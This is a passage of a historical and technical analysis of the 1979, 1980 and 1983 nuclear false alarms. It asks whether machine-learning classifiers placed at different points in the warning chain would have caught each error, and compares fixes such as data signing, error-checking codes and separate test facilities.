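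The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times. The test data were live for three minutes, and NORAD assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after they appeared. Both accounts may be right, since the officers on the conference could have reached that conclusion before NORAD's formal assessment. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Brown's figure of 200 covers only missiles from submarines, so it does not contradict the total of 1,400 missiles given elsewhere.

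Sources disagree more seriously about which forces went on alert. According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, but without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. But *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces were on full alert.

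Brown's version seems more reliable because he wrote it within two weeks of the event, for a reader who could check it. He clearly also wanted to reassure, though, since the memorandum ends with points to make to Congress, the media and allies. Later writers may have mixed in details from June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines. Kimball places the 3 a.m. call to the President's national security adviser in June 1980, while the National Security Archive's 2012 account places it in November 1979, so at least one account has certainly mixed up the two events.

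### A wrong tape or a failed test

NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and this software "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display", according to the National Security Archive. The U.S. Space Force says the test was scheduled and meant to run on an off-line backup system. The Archive calls the popular story that somebody loaded the wrong tape a distortion. In UPI's (2019) version of that story, a lieutenant colonel accidentally fed a war-games tape into a missile-warning computer, and in Wright's, a technician inserted a training tape.

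Official wording probably encouraged the tape story. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told NATO allies that a "test tape" had gone out by accident. Brown wrote more cautiously of the "inadvertent introduction" of a test attack scenario, without naming a culprit.

NORAD could not reproduce the failure, which was in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. After four months of investigation and a last test in February 1980, NORAD's commander, General Hartinger, wrote a letter in which he left open whether a person, a computer or both were at fault. The National Security Archive has published the letter.

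Where the data entered the system matters more for the replay than who was to blame, but it is also unclear. Brown says the scenario reached the display, while Hart and Goldwater say it reached NORAD's computer system. The Space Force mentions hundreds of artificial launch messages, and the name of the device that failed suggests that it handled messages. The simulated attack therefore probably entered as sensor messages, before the computer had processed them. If it went straight to the screens, it would have bypassed a fusion classifier.

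### Content and provenance

On 9 November the data described a large number of missiles and their tracks. This content would have been in-distribution for any machine trained on simulated attacks. Only the provenance was false, because the data came from a test program rather than a radar or satellite.

A simulation-trained classifier might even score such data as more typical of an attack than a real attack would be. Every attack in its training data is a scenario that somebody wrote, and the people who wrote NORAD's test scenario probably had the same intelligence about Soviet forces and the same ideas about how a war would begin. Soviet planners would have designed the real attack, and it would have included failed missiles, late launches and other things that no scenario writer had thought of. Flaws in the simulation make the problem worse. If simulated tracks are slightly too smooth,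 for example, the classifier can learn to treat smoothness as a sign of an attack, because all its training attacks have it.

Bayes' rule can also compare a real attack with leaked test data. If the simulation is faithful, the display is about equally probable under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the display barely changes the odds. Those odds depend on how often test data leak. In the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater cover, a simulated mass attack reached the live system once, a rate of about 0.67 leaks per year. With the invented rate of one attack per 1,000 years, the odds of a real attack are about 1 to 670. A leak rate based on a single event could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even then a leak would be much more likely than an attack in peacetime.

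A classifier that has only the categories "attack" and "ordinary event" cannot make this comparison. Its designers could probably have added a category for leaked tests without knowing that this false alarm would happen, because NORAD officials had already seen a problem with testing on this system. According to the National Security Archive, the officials had asked for an isolated computer for tests but did not get one because of a lack of funds.

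The extra category would not have helped much, because its examples would be the same scenarios that already appear under "attack". If designers train a network on 1,000 scenarios, each labeled once as "attack" and once as "test", its best possible output is an attack score of 0.5 for every one. If each scenario appears three times as "attack" and once as "test", the best attack score is 0.75. Either number reflects only the proportions the designers chose, because nothing in the input separates the two cases.

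### The three machines on 9 November

A sensor classifier would have received an ordinary night's signal from its satellite or radar and found no missiles in it. It counts as a miss under both training assumptions because the simulated attack never passed through it. This verdict is fairly firm because it relies only on Brown's statement that the sensors were working and had detected nothing.

A simulation-trained fusion classifier that received only processed tracks would probably have confirmed the attack with a high score. The period-trained version would have registered an enormous departure from ordinary days, since no earlier day's record contained 200 missiles heading for North America. Whether it confirmed the attack or abstained would depend on how its designers had decided to interpret such a departure.

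A machine trained on the period's missile display conferences would also have learned a great deal about sunlight and forest fires but very little about this kind of error, which arises inside the warning system. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the routine conferences of 1979 and the first half of 1980 began with a physical detection or a change to the sensors. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), in a discussion of AI and the June 1980 alarm, separates these conferences from events in which a computer or communications equipment produces false information.

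The result changes if the fusion classifier also receives live sensor status, which must include both whether each sensor is working and whether it has detected anything, because a jammed or destroyed sensor also reports no missiles. Suppose the satellites have a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a mass attack while appearing to work normally, the radars have the same chance, and the two failures are independent. Both would then miss a real attack one time in a million. Even if the tracks alone favoured an attack by 1,000 to 1, the combined evidence would be 1,000 to 1 against it.

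A fusion classifier that received sensor status could have rejected the alarm, but only if it had learned to use that status. In a typical simulated attack, the tracks and the sensors agree. A network trained on such attacks can tell them from ordinary days by the tracks alone, so it need not learn to use the sensor status. The designers would have to add training cases in which the tracks and sensors disagree, or handwrite a rule against confirming an attack that no working sensor has detected. With the handwritten rule, the learned part of the system would contribute almost nothing to rejecting the alarm.

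A briefing assistant at SAC or the Pentagon would probably have rejected the alarm too, because it could compare NORAD's display with data directly from the sensors. The simulation-trained version was also trained on exercise scripts, so it might have recognised the scenario as a script and flagged a possible test, or it might have followed the script and advised what officers do next in an exercise. A test schedule would have settled the matter more simply. Brown afterwards forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning all concerned, which suggests that on 9 November not everybody knew about the test.

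### Other tests that became alarms

Podvig recounts that test data had already caused alarms in the Soviet Union. On 13 January 1978, a senior party official was visiting an early-warning radar in the Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without notifying his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979, the system processed a calibration trajectory of an American missile as if it were real. Neither error led anyone to start the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

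The 1978 case would have been harder for a fusion classifier than NORAD's alarm. The false attack came from the radar's own computer and arrived through the normal channel, so the radar's status would have been consistent with the alarm. The Soviet warning satellites were still in development and were designed to watch American missile fields, so there was presumably no second type of sensor to check the radar against. A simulation-trained fusion classifier at the army's command post would probably have classified the attack as real, even if it received sensor status as an input. The calibration trajectory might have been harder still, because a recording of a real flight, if that is what it was, would not have contained even the small flaws of a simulation.

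Two more cases followed in the United States on consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes tests on 5 March 1980 at a new Pave Paws radar in the west that was not yet in service. Two simulations ran correctly, but in a third the radar's computer treated one simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference within about a minute. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite system, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. An accompanying memorandum from the Pentagon's research chief traces the mistake to Buckley, Colorado, where someone gave the Australian station the wrong order.

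Nobody believed for long that the test on 6 March was a real attack. The organisers had briefed all participants 72 hours in advance, switched on warning lights at NORAD to mark the test and opened a telephone line between all users. NORAD still held a missile display conference four minutes after the error, as its procedures required. But the people on the call already knew where the data came from, so they did not need to work it out from the content.

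In November, Brown had told Carter that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated". His new rule covered the connection between the test computer and the main system in Cheyenne Mountain, but the March errors came from a radar site and a satellite ground station.

### If the simulation enters every feed

The two March errors could in principle have happened at the same time, with the radar and the satellite station both transmitting the same simulated attack. Each sensor's status would then support the other's, which would satisfy the rule of dual phenomenology. A fusion classifier that used sensor status would confirm the attack, and a briefing assistant at SAC would find two displays in agreement.

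Only a sensor classifier might still produce contrary evidence, and only if the simulation entered after the point where the classifier reads the raw signal. The classifier would then output "no missile" while its own station reported an attack. If the simulation replaced the raw signal, the classifier would probably confirm the attack too.

One could train another classifier to recognise the small flaws that give a simulation away, such as repeating noise or launches at suspiciously round times. This might work for a while, but the people who write simulations try to remove these flaws to make the tests realistic. The classifier would do worst against the most realistic simulations, which are also the most likely to fool officers.

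Other safeguards record provenance directly:

- A test flag is a mark in each message that identifies it as simulated. It is cheap, and every later computer and display can act on it, but it fails if somebody forgets to set it or a program drops it on the way. The switch in Australia had much the same weakness.
- With signed data, each sensor uses a secret key to attach a code to every message, and the receiving computer checks that the code is valid. A test program without the key cannot produce valid messages. Each message also needs a time or serial number, so that an old recording does not pass as new.
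- Physical separation means that the test equipment has no connection to the live system, so simulated data have no route to the display.

Signatures would have exposed the false attack of 9 November if the test program had no access to the sensors' keys. They would not necessarily have exposed the Soviet false alarm of January 1978, because the radar's own computer generated the false data and would have signed them with a valid key. To prevent this, engineers would have to place the key close to the antenna or infrared detector, so that data are signed before they reach any computer that can run a simulation, or use a separate key for training mode.

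Separation has a different gap, because tests of the live connections, such as the 6 March test involving NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, cannot run on isolated equipment. These tests have to rely on flags, signatures and advance notice.

### A separate building or a better classifier

NORAD separated testing from live operations by setting up an off-site test facility in Colorado Springs. The facility was a working equivalent of the computers in Cheyenne Mountain and cost $16 million, according to GAO. Programmers could develop new software there and test it under heavy load without touching the live system. Hart and Goldwater describe it as "electrically and physically separated" from the mountain. It began operating on 29 September 1980, less than eleven months after the false attack. Once senior officials recognised the need, approvals took less than two months instead of the usual twelve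 to eighteen.

For this type of error, the facility was a better remedy than any of the three machines. It works equally well for crude and realistic simulated attacks because it does not have to recognise them. It also takes no time during an alarm, when officers have only minutes. Engineers can check it by tracing cables, whereas verifying the error rate that a fusion classifier would need could take thousands of years. NORAD needed somewhere to finish testing its new computers anyway, so the money was not spent only on preventing false alarms.

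Separating test data also makes the remaining alarms more credible. If it cuts leaks a hundredfold, the odds of a real attack in the earlier calculation rise from 1 in 670 to about 1 in 7. Officers who had learned in 1979 that a mass attack on the screen was probably a test would have to unlearn that, and any classifier built with the old rate would have to be updated.

The facility would not have prevented either of the March 1980 errors, which began at sensor sites far from Cheyenne Mountain. To address those errors, the Joint Chiefs of Staff planned a software change at the radar and a new procedure for the satellite tests. A later audit, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, found that false events continued despite NORAD's corrections. That finding covers false events of every kind, so it is weak evidence about test data. The auditors also found that NORAD's software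 was hard to change because the system did not keep its functions separate.

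## The 1980 chip failure, an error outside the classifier's view

The 1979 test attack probably entered NORAD's system as sensor messages, near the start of processing. The false attacks of May and June 1980 arose at the end, in a device that prepared NORAD's results for transmission. NORAD's sensors and main computer detected no attack, and its own screens stayed clear while other command posts received reports of up to 9,000 missiles.

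### How a zero became a 2

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were open. These messages had the same form as attack messages, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles (Borning, 1987). One wrong digit could therefore make a filler message look like a report of an attack.

A minicomputer called a communications multiplexer assembled the messages, formatting the results of NORAD's analysis for SAC, the Pentagon, the alternate centre in Maryland and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. According to Hart and Goldwater, a faulty chip in this device replaced some of the zeros with 2s, in random fields of messages to random posts.

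The chip was a 74175, which stores four binary digits, or bits. In the usual codes for decimal digits, 0 (0000) and 2 (0010) differ in a single bit, so one wrong bit would have been enough to turn a 0 into a 2. This is only a plausible reading of the fault, and it does not explain two of the false counts, 9,000 and 6, because 9 (1001) and 6 (0110) each differ from 0 in two bits.

The Secretary of Defense told President Carter that NORAD's own display received its data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer. The crew in Cheyenne Mountain were the people best qualified to explain the false numbers, but they could not see them because they had no means of inspecting the outgoing messages. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), they had to assume that the other posts were receiving the same data as they were.

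Investigators never fully explained the chip's behaviour. Four analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins, and Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive. In August the physical cause was still unknown. The diagnosis of a bad chip is therefore well supported but not proved. It is much more certain that the fault lay between NORAD's main computer and the other posts, and the verdicts below depend mainly on that location.

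### Three false attacks in ten days

The false counts on the three days were as follows. "Submarine" and "land" refer to where the missiles had supposedly been launched.

| | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 for six seconds | None | 9,000, about as briefly |
| 3 June, at the start | 2, then 200 (submarine) | None | None |
| 3 June, after 6 minutes | 2,020 (land) | None | None |
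| 3 June, after 12 minutes | Not recorded | 200 (submarine) | None |
| 3 June, a few minutes later | Not recorded | Probably 220 (land), all shown as already landed | None |
| 6 June, in the first seconds | 2,000 (land) | 6 | 2,020 |

On 28 May, the numbers vanished too quickly for anyone to act on them. Officers recognised an anomaly, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The alarm of 3 June came in the middle of the night and lasted about half an hour. When SAC's display showed missiles launched from submarines, its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent all alert crews to their bombers and tankers within two minutes and had them start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. Six minutes after the first alarm, the display filled again, this time with missiles launched from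 the Soviet Union.

Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, gives the times of the events that followed. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference 14 minutes after the incident began and later raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say this second step was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. However, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off in response to the conference. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number, and SAC stood down a minute later.

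To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June and waited for the error to return, which it did on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first false number, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. The conference ended after about four minutes, but false numbers kept appearing for another ten, and SAC kept its alert until 17 minutes after the start.

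NORAD had installed a "software trap" between the two alarms. It was meant to recognise a repeat of the error and stop the false data from going out, but it did not identify the error in time. The published documents do not explain why.

Sources differ on when the second June alarm began and, more widely, on how long the alarms lasted. Hart and Goldwater put the start at 3:38 p.m., while Budura's times imply a start 11 minutes later. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the Secretary of State that each alarm had lasted about three minutes, and Borning also reports that an alert was cancelled after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. Those figures probably cover only the first phase. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, writes that the right people recognised the false indications within two to three minutes, which is compatible with a formal alert that ran much longer.

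### Three reasons for disbelief

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data of 3 June were wrong. They based this on three observations:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any logical sequence that a missile attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving very different numbers.

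The strongest evidence against the warning was that the direct sensor feeds to SAC and the Pentagon, which bypassed the multiplexer, showed no missiles. SAC had no direct feed from the radars relevant to the 2,020 land-launched missiles, but the satellites should have detected those launches several minutes earlier.

The illogical sequence became stronger evidence over time. A jump from 2 missiles to 200 in 18 seconds is odd but conceivable if many submarines fire together. It is much harder to explain why 200 missiles in flight would disappear from a display, or why 220 others would appear only after they had landed.

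The most direct sign of the fault was that different posts showed different counts. NORAD sent all of them the same analysis, so a real attack would have produced matching counts. But staff at one post could notice the mismatch only by talking to another post.

Disbelief in the alarm did not stop the crews from starting their engines. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. Brown defended this, arguing that the United States no longer kept armed bombers in the air as it had in the 1950s and 1960s, so it had to raise their readiness at every warning, however unlikely. Even if a machine had classified the alarm as false and convinced the officer, the crews would still have been alerted unless this rule had also changed.

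### Classifiers upstream of the fault

A sensor classifier on a satellite or radar would have received ordinary signals on all three days and reported no missiles. A fusion classifier on NORAD's main computer would have combined those reports and correctly found no attack. Both results are misses, whether the classifier was period-trained or simulation-trained, because the false numbers arose after the classifiers had run. A briefing assistant at NORAD would also have missed the alarm, because the screens it read were clear.

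These verdicts are the firmest in the whole replay, because all the official accounts agree on the position of the multiplexer.

The fusion classifier's "no attack" might have reassured SAC, depending on how NORAD sent it. If NORAD sent the classifier's score in the same messages as the missile counts, the faulty chip could have altered it too, for example from 0.00 to 0.20 or even 2.00. The chip could not have altered a score sent by telephone, but even without a classifier, NORAD's staff reported by telephone that no sensor had detected anything.

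### A detector on the outgoing line

A more promising position is the outgoing line, after the multiplexer. If NORAD had installed an anomaly detector there, a program that learns what normal messages look like and flags the rest, it would have flagged a count of 200, or even of 2.

A period-trained detector, however, would have learned from years of messages that contained only zeros, apart from an occasional test or fault. A real attack report would be as unfamiliar to it as a corrupted one. It would flag both with near certainty, so the likelihood ratio of its flag is about 1. With the invented attack rate used earlier and NORAD's estimate of two or three false messages a year, the odds of a real attack are about 1 to 2,500. These odds are good reason to doubt a non-zero message in peacetime, but they come entirely from the base rates.

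The detector's usefulness also depends on what it does with a flagged message. If it blocks the message, it will stop false alarms but will also stop a real warning. If it only passes on a flag, an officer at SAC learns that the message is unusual, which the officer already knows from seeing 200 missiles on the screen.

A detector also trained on simulated attack messages would do better, because it could learn how real counts should develop: missiles appear in flight before they land, they do not vanish, and the counts sent to all posts agree. If it monitored every outgoing line at once, it could have rejected the alarm of 3 June on the staff's second and third grounds. It would probably have abstained for the first few seconds, while only SAC had received anything, unless it immediately detected that the other lines still carried zeros. It would fail against a fault that sent the same plausible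 numbers to every post.

A designer who already knew about the fault could have used an even simpler test, but the rules of the replay forbid that knowledge. Almost all the false counts consisted only of 0s and 2s. Of the 999 non-zero numbers that fit in a three-digit field, only seven do, so if every number were equally likely in a real attack, a count of 200 or 220 would favour this fault by roughly 140 to 1. The test would still have passed the 9,000 of 28 May and the 6 of 6 June as genuine. NORAD's software trap had the same difficulty in practice. Its designers had seen the error before they built it, and the error still got past them three days later.

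A better solution, which requires no learning, is to also give the detector a copy of what the main computer sent to the multiplexer, so that it can compare the multiplexer's input and output. If a zero goes in and a 2 comes out, there is an error, however plausible the number looks. A genuine attack report passes because it appears in both copies.

### Two briefing assistants at SAC

A briefing assistant at SAC that read only NORAD's display would have been poorly placed to judge the warning in the first two minutes of the 3 June alarm, when the controller had to act. The simulation-trained version might well have confirmed the attack, because the test scenario of November 1979 had also shown more than 200 missiles from submarines, and 200 was therefore an ordinary number for a scripted attack. The period-trained version would more likely have abstained. Its logs could have included the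 November false alarm and perhaps the 2,020 missiles of 28 May, but no count of how common false computer messages were.

After six minutes, the evidence of a false alarm would have been stronger, since the submarine missiles had vanished and the number 2,020 had returned. Both versions would probably have switched to rejecting the warning or at least abstaining. By then the crews had started their engines and shut them down again.

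If the assistant also had direct access to the satellite and Pave Paws data, it would very probably have rejected the alarm within the first minute, under both training assumptions. As in 1979, it would need to know that the feeds were working. The duty officers made the same simple inference. According to the Secretary of Defense, they were aware from the beginning that the alarm was probably false because there were no sensor indications.

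On 6 June, even the assistant without the direct feed would probably have rejected the alarm, because its logs now included the similar numbers from three days before. But an assistant that had learned to associate sudden large counts with a faulty computer would also tend to reject a real attack that began that afternoon. The Secretary of Defense worried about the same effect on people, and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack preceded by stray data. The direct feed protects against this mistake because it would show whether there were any missiles.

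### The repairs of 1980

The Department of Defense blamed the June alarms on three things: the circuit failure, computer programs with too little error detection, and the NORAD crew's inability to monitor what they were sending. It judged that correcting any one of them beforehand would have prevented the alarms or ended them sooner. The department did not list poor assessment of whether missiles were flying as a cause, and none of the repairs improved that assessment.

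Error checking needed the most technical work. The system already used simple checks, but its computers removed and restored them as messages passed from one element to the next. Parity, one of the simplest checks, adds a bit recording whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If a fault turns 0000 into 0010, the parity changes and the receiver can detect the error. But if the equipment removes the old parity bit and calculates a new one after the fault, the new bit matches the wrong digit and the receiver can't detect the error. Parity also doesn't detect any error that alters two bits, such as one that turns 0 (0000) into 9 (1001).

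NORAD therefore adopted a cyclic redundancy code. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carrying, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and checks that the remainders match. With the divisor 1011, for example, the message 0000 has the remainder 000, while 0010 has the remainder 110. If a chip changes 0000 to 0010 after the sender has attached 000, the receiver calculates 110 and discards the message. If the chip makes the change before the sender calculates the remainder, the sender attaches 110 to the wrong message and the receiver accepts it. The code therefore protects only against errors introduced after the remainder is calculated, and a classifier's protection likewise depends on where the error occurs.

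Unlike a learned detector, the code has an error rate that engineers can calculate in advance. A code with 16 check bits, a common length, misses about one in 65,536 long random errors, whether or not anyone has seen the error before. The rate is the same for filler messages and attack reports, so the code can discard corrupted messages without bias against rare ones. The Department of Defense accepted a further three-month delay in returning the main warning system to full operation so that programmers could install the code.

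NORAD also changed the filler messages to contain only the state of the line. They no longer had fields for missiles, so a stray 2 could not turn one into an attack report. This was probably the most effective repair for its cost, because the similarity between filler messages and attack reports had made a single wrong digit so dangerous.

A new display showed NORAD's crew what they were sending, and monitors on the outgoing lines set off an alarm in the command post whenever a warning message went out. These monitors are in effect the anomaly detector described above without the machine learning, and they too react the same way to an attack and a fault. They are useful because the alarm goes to NORAD, where an officer can compare the message with the sensor data and telephone the other posts if the message is false. According to GAO, NORAD's commander also had to release every outgoing warning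 message after the change.

Other measures gave the staff more than one way to check whether a warning was real. *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980) informed Carter that a permanently open telephone line connected the command posts so that people could override false computer indications. NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. SAC changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed before alerting the aircraft. That rule adds one line to a checklist and gives SAC the main benefit of the better-informed briefing assistant.

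Machine learning might still have helped a little by predicting which circuit boards were about to fail. The warning system contained 552 boards similar to the one that failed, all of commercial rather than military quality, and engineers could not replace them quickly. A classifier could have been trained on records of small transmission errors, and the six seconds of false data on 28 May were the kind of early sign it would have used. But training would have required many recorded failures, and NORAD had not recorded them before June 1980. It would first have needed to add error-checking codes to produce the data.

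### Where the classifier sits

A classifier can correct only the errors in what it receives, but the officer acts on what arrives at the end of the chain, so false alarms from later stages add to the classifier's own. The fusion classifier in the earlier example falsely confirmed about 1.6 attacks a year. If the equipment after it produced another two or three false reports a year, the officer would receive about four. Even a perfect classifier would leave the two or three from the equipment. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because not every false message from the equipment would depict an attack.

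Moving the classifier closer to the officer exposes it to more faults but leaves it with less evidence. A classifier at the satellite has the full brightness readings but can't detect errors that the multiplexer introduces later. At SAC's display, it receives those errors but has only a few digits to judge them by. The better-informed briefing assistant avoids this tradeoff because it can use a second line from the sensors to SAC, which bypasses the faulty equipment. Officers used that line on 3 June without an assistant.

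## Sunlight on clouds in 1983, an unfamiliar background mistaken for missiles

In the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, the error came from sunlight on clouds in the satellite's own signal. A sensor classifier would therefore have had to classify that sunlight, whereas the false data of 1979 and 1980 would not have reached it.

The computer program that mistook the sunlight for missiles was already a kind of classifier, although engineers had presumably written its rules by hand. The replay replaces those rules with learned ones. The satellites' designers were particularly proud that computers, not people, made the assessment, according to *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), a post on Podvig's blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

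### How the Oko satellites worked

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". Their long elliptical orbits rose to about 39,700 kilometres above the Earth and dipped to about 600, according to Podvig (2002), *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. Each satellite moved slowly near the top of its orbit, high over Europe, and from there it viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, at the edge of the Earth's disc, rather than from straight above. It orbited twice a day and had this view for about six hours.

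From this angle, a climbing missile stood out against black space, and the air absorbed some of the reflected sunlight. The air also hid the missile at first. Forden and colleagues estimate that a satellite would see the exhaust only above 10 to 15 kilometres at a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, and only above 30 to 40 kilometres at 4.3 micrometres. They believe the Soviet designers used one of these two bands but do not know which.

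Each satellite had six hours of useful viewing, so it took at least four to watch the fields around the clock. The designers planned for up to nine, mainly, Podvig writes, so that several could watch the same area at once and direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would be less likely to blind them all. Soviet engineers therefore expected some trouble from the sun well before 1983.

The main telescope had a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor. Several smaller telescopes probably supplied wide-angle pictures in infrared and visible light, which operators used as an auxiliary channel. In *EKS*, Hendrickx describes infrared sensors that scanned a wide field and more sensitive infrared television cameras that were better for zooming in on a target and working out its path. The satellites sent their images in real time to Serpukhov-15, a control centre south of Moscow,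 where a computer processed the data automatically.

### The alarm and its explanation

Shortly after midnight Moscow time, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Over the next few minutes it reported more launches, five in all, and the alarm rose to "missile attack". Podvig writes that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but that the visual channel did not confirm a launch. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, also doubted that anyone would start a war with so few missiles, and he reported that the alarm was false.

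The best-known physical explanation comes from Forden and colleagues. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was reaching the top of its orbit, and a line from it to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have continued to the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little reaches any one observer. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors and sent far more of it to the detectors. High clouds also lie above much of the air that would otherwise absorb this light. As different clouds began to reflect, the computer counted one launch after another.

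The sunlight explanation is a reconstruction from orbits and optics, and the three analysts who proposed it call the high clouds over Malmstrom a "guess". Their explanation also works much better at 2.7 micrometres than at 4.3. If the air hides a missile below 30 kilometres at 4.3 micrometres, it should also hide a cloud at 10 or 12 kilometres, so the satellite would have had to use the 2.7-micrometre band.

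The time of day is a bigger difficulty. When it was shortly after midnight in Moscow, it was early afternoon in Montana, and the late-September sun stood about 40 degrees above the horizon. By Podvig's figures, a satellite with a grazing view is less than about 12 degrees above the horizon there. A level mirror would have reflected the sunlight upwards at 40 degrees, well above the satellite. To reach the satellite, the light would have had to reflect off surfaces tilted by at least 14 degrees, or pass through cloud that scattered it forward rather than reflecting it like a mirror. The alignment must therefore have been looser than the account implies. Hendrickx's version, in which the setting sun blinded the satellite, fits the time of day no better, at least for Montana.

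A high-level commission set up by the Soviet military reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. That finding is consistent with mirror-like clouds but does not establish that they were present. The replay therefore assumes only that the signal was bright, looked like one or more points and came from no higher than the clouds.

Sources also conflict on simpler facts. Forden and colleagues count nine satellites in orbit that night, while Podvig counts seven. His list of launches and estimated lifetimes supports seven, and the system did not reach nine until June 1987. Forden and colleagues also give the orbit a high point of about 32,000 kilometres, a low point of 1,200 and a period of twelve hours, but a satellite at those heights would circle the Earth in under ten. Podvig's heights fit a twelve-hour orbit. One semi-official Russian history dates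 the alarm to July 1983, which *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes as a possible error.

Sources also disagree about the system's status. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) quotes retired general Vasily Lata as saying that the satellites were still in pilot operation and outside the control loop, but Podvig writes that the military had formally accepted them the previous December. According to the same PIR Center article, Petrov changed his story about the visual operators, saying in some interviews that he had orders not to use their information and in others that its absence helped him decide. This matters for understanding how the people reasoned, but much less for a sensor classifier, which would have had only the infrared signal.

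### What a period-trained classifier could have learned

By September 1983 the Soviet Union had plenty of satellite data but little variety in it. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a self-destruct package that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed this way. The military accepted the system for limited service in 1978, when no more than two satellites were working at any time.

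Until early 1981 the satellites' paths over the ground lay about 30 degrees too far west for them to watch the missile fields. Podvig thinks they were most likely observing test launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. In February and March 1981 controllers moved the four working satellites to where they could see the operational bases. Going by Podvig's list, about five were working at the autumn equinox of 1981 and at least seven a year later.

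Between March 1981 and the alarm, the satellites would have collected about 30,000 hours of useful viewing. Forden and colleagues estimate that a Soviet satellite scanned its field every three to four seconds, which gives around 30 million scans. That is a large training set, but it covers only two autumn equinoxes. Because each satellite passed the missile fields a few minutes earlier every day, it viewed them under any particular combination of season and sun angle about once a year at most. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the alignment during the alarm may have been the first since the system became operational. If it had occurred before on a day without high clouds, the recording would have shown nothing unusual and been labelled "no missile".

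The missile examples have a different weakness. Nobody launched missiles from Montana in these years, so nearly all the real plumes in the training data would have come from Vandenberg, and nearly all the images of Montana would have been labelled "no missile". A network can fit such data perfectly by learning to recognise the background and ignoring the plume. It would then have rejected a real attack from Montana as confidently as the false alarm of 26 September.

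Competent designers would probably have noticed this, since it has nothing to do with sunlight. They could have cut recorded plumes out of the California data and pasted them onto views of Montana, which would have forced the classifier to rely on the bright points themselves. In most of its training examples, sharply bright points were missiles and sunlit clouds were dim. A cloud as bright as a missile would have been an out-of-distribution input. Classifiers can be overconfident on inputs far from their training data, so this one could quite possibly have given the cloud a high score for "missile".

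### Two ways to simulate a sunlit cloud

Whether simulation could have supplied the missing clouds depends on how its designers modelled reflection. A diffuse model, which describes most clouds reasonably well most of the time, assumes that a cloud scatters sunlight evenly in all directions, as matte paper does. At a grazing angle, with absorbing air in the way, all the clouds simulated with this model would have looked dim. A classifier trained on thousands of them would have been even more confident that bright points are missiles, and would have performed worse on 26 September than one trained without them.

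A model with mirror-like reflection gives a very different result, because a mirror shows the sun's disc itself. An ideal mirror at the right angle is about 46,000 times as bright as an ideal matte white surface under an overhead sun. Clouds are far dimmer than that. Their flat ice crystals can reflect like tiny mirrors, but they cover only part of a cloud, return only part of the light and wobble as they fall, which spreads the reflection out. By changing the assumed number and steadiness of the crystals, a designer could make the simulated reflection anything from too faint to detect to brighter than a missile.

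The bright glints would have been the useful training examples, because once some clouds in the data are as bright as missiles, the network can't separate the two by brightness and has to learn another difference. A cloud model with only level ice crystals might still have placed glints at the wrong hours, given the height of the sun over Montana that afternoon.

A designer with no knowledge of the coming alarm could plausibly have included mirror-like clouds in the simulation. Pilots had long reported bright images of the sun on clouds below them, and Soviet engineers had planned overlapping coverage partly because of reflections. But the engineers had also chosen the grazing view to suppress reflected sunlight, and may well have considered the problem solved. A simulation with these clouds and one without them are therefore both fair under the rules of the replay, and they lead to different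 verdicts.

### Movement and brightness over time

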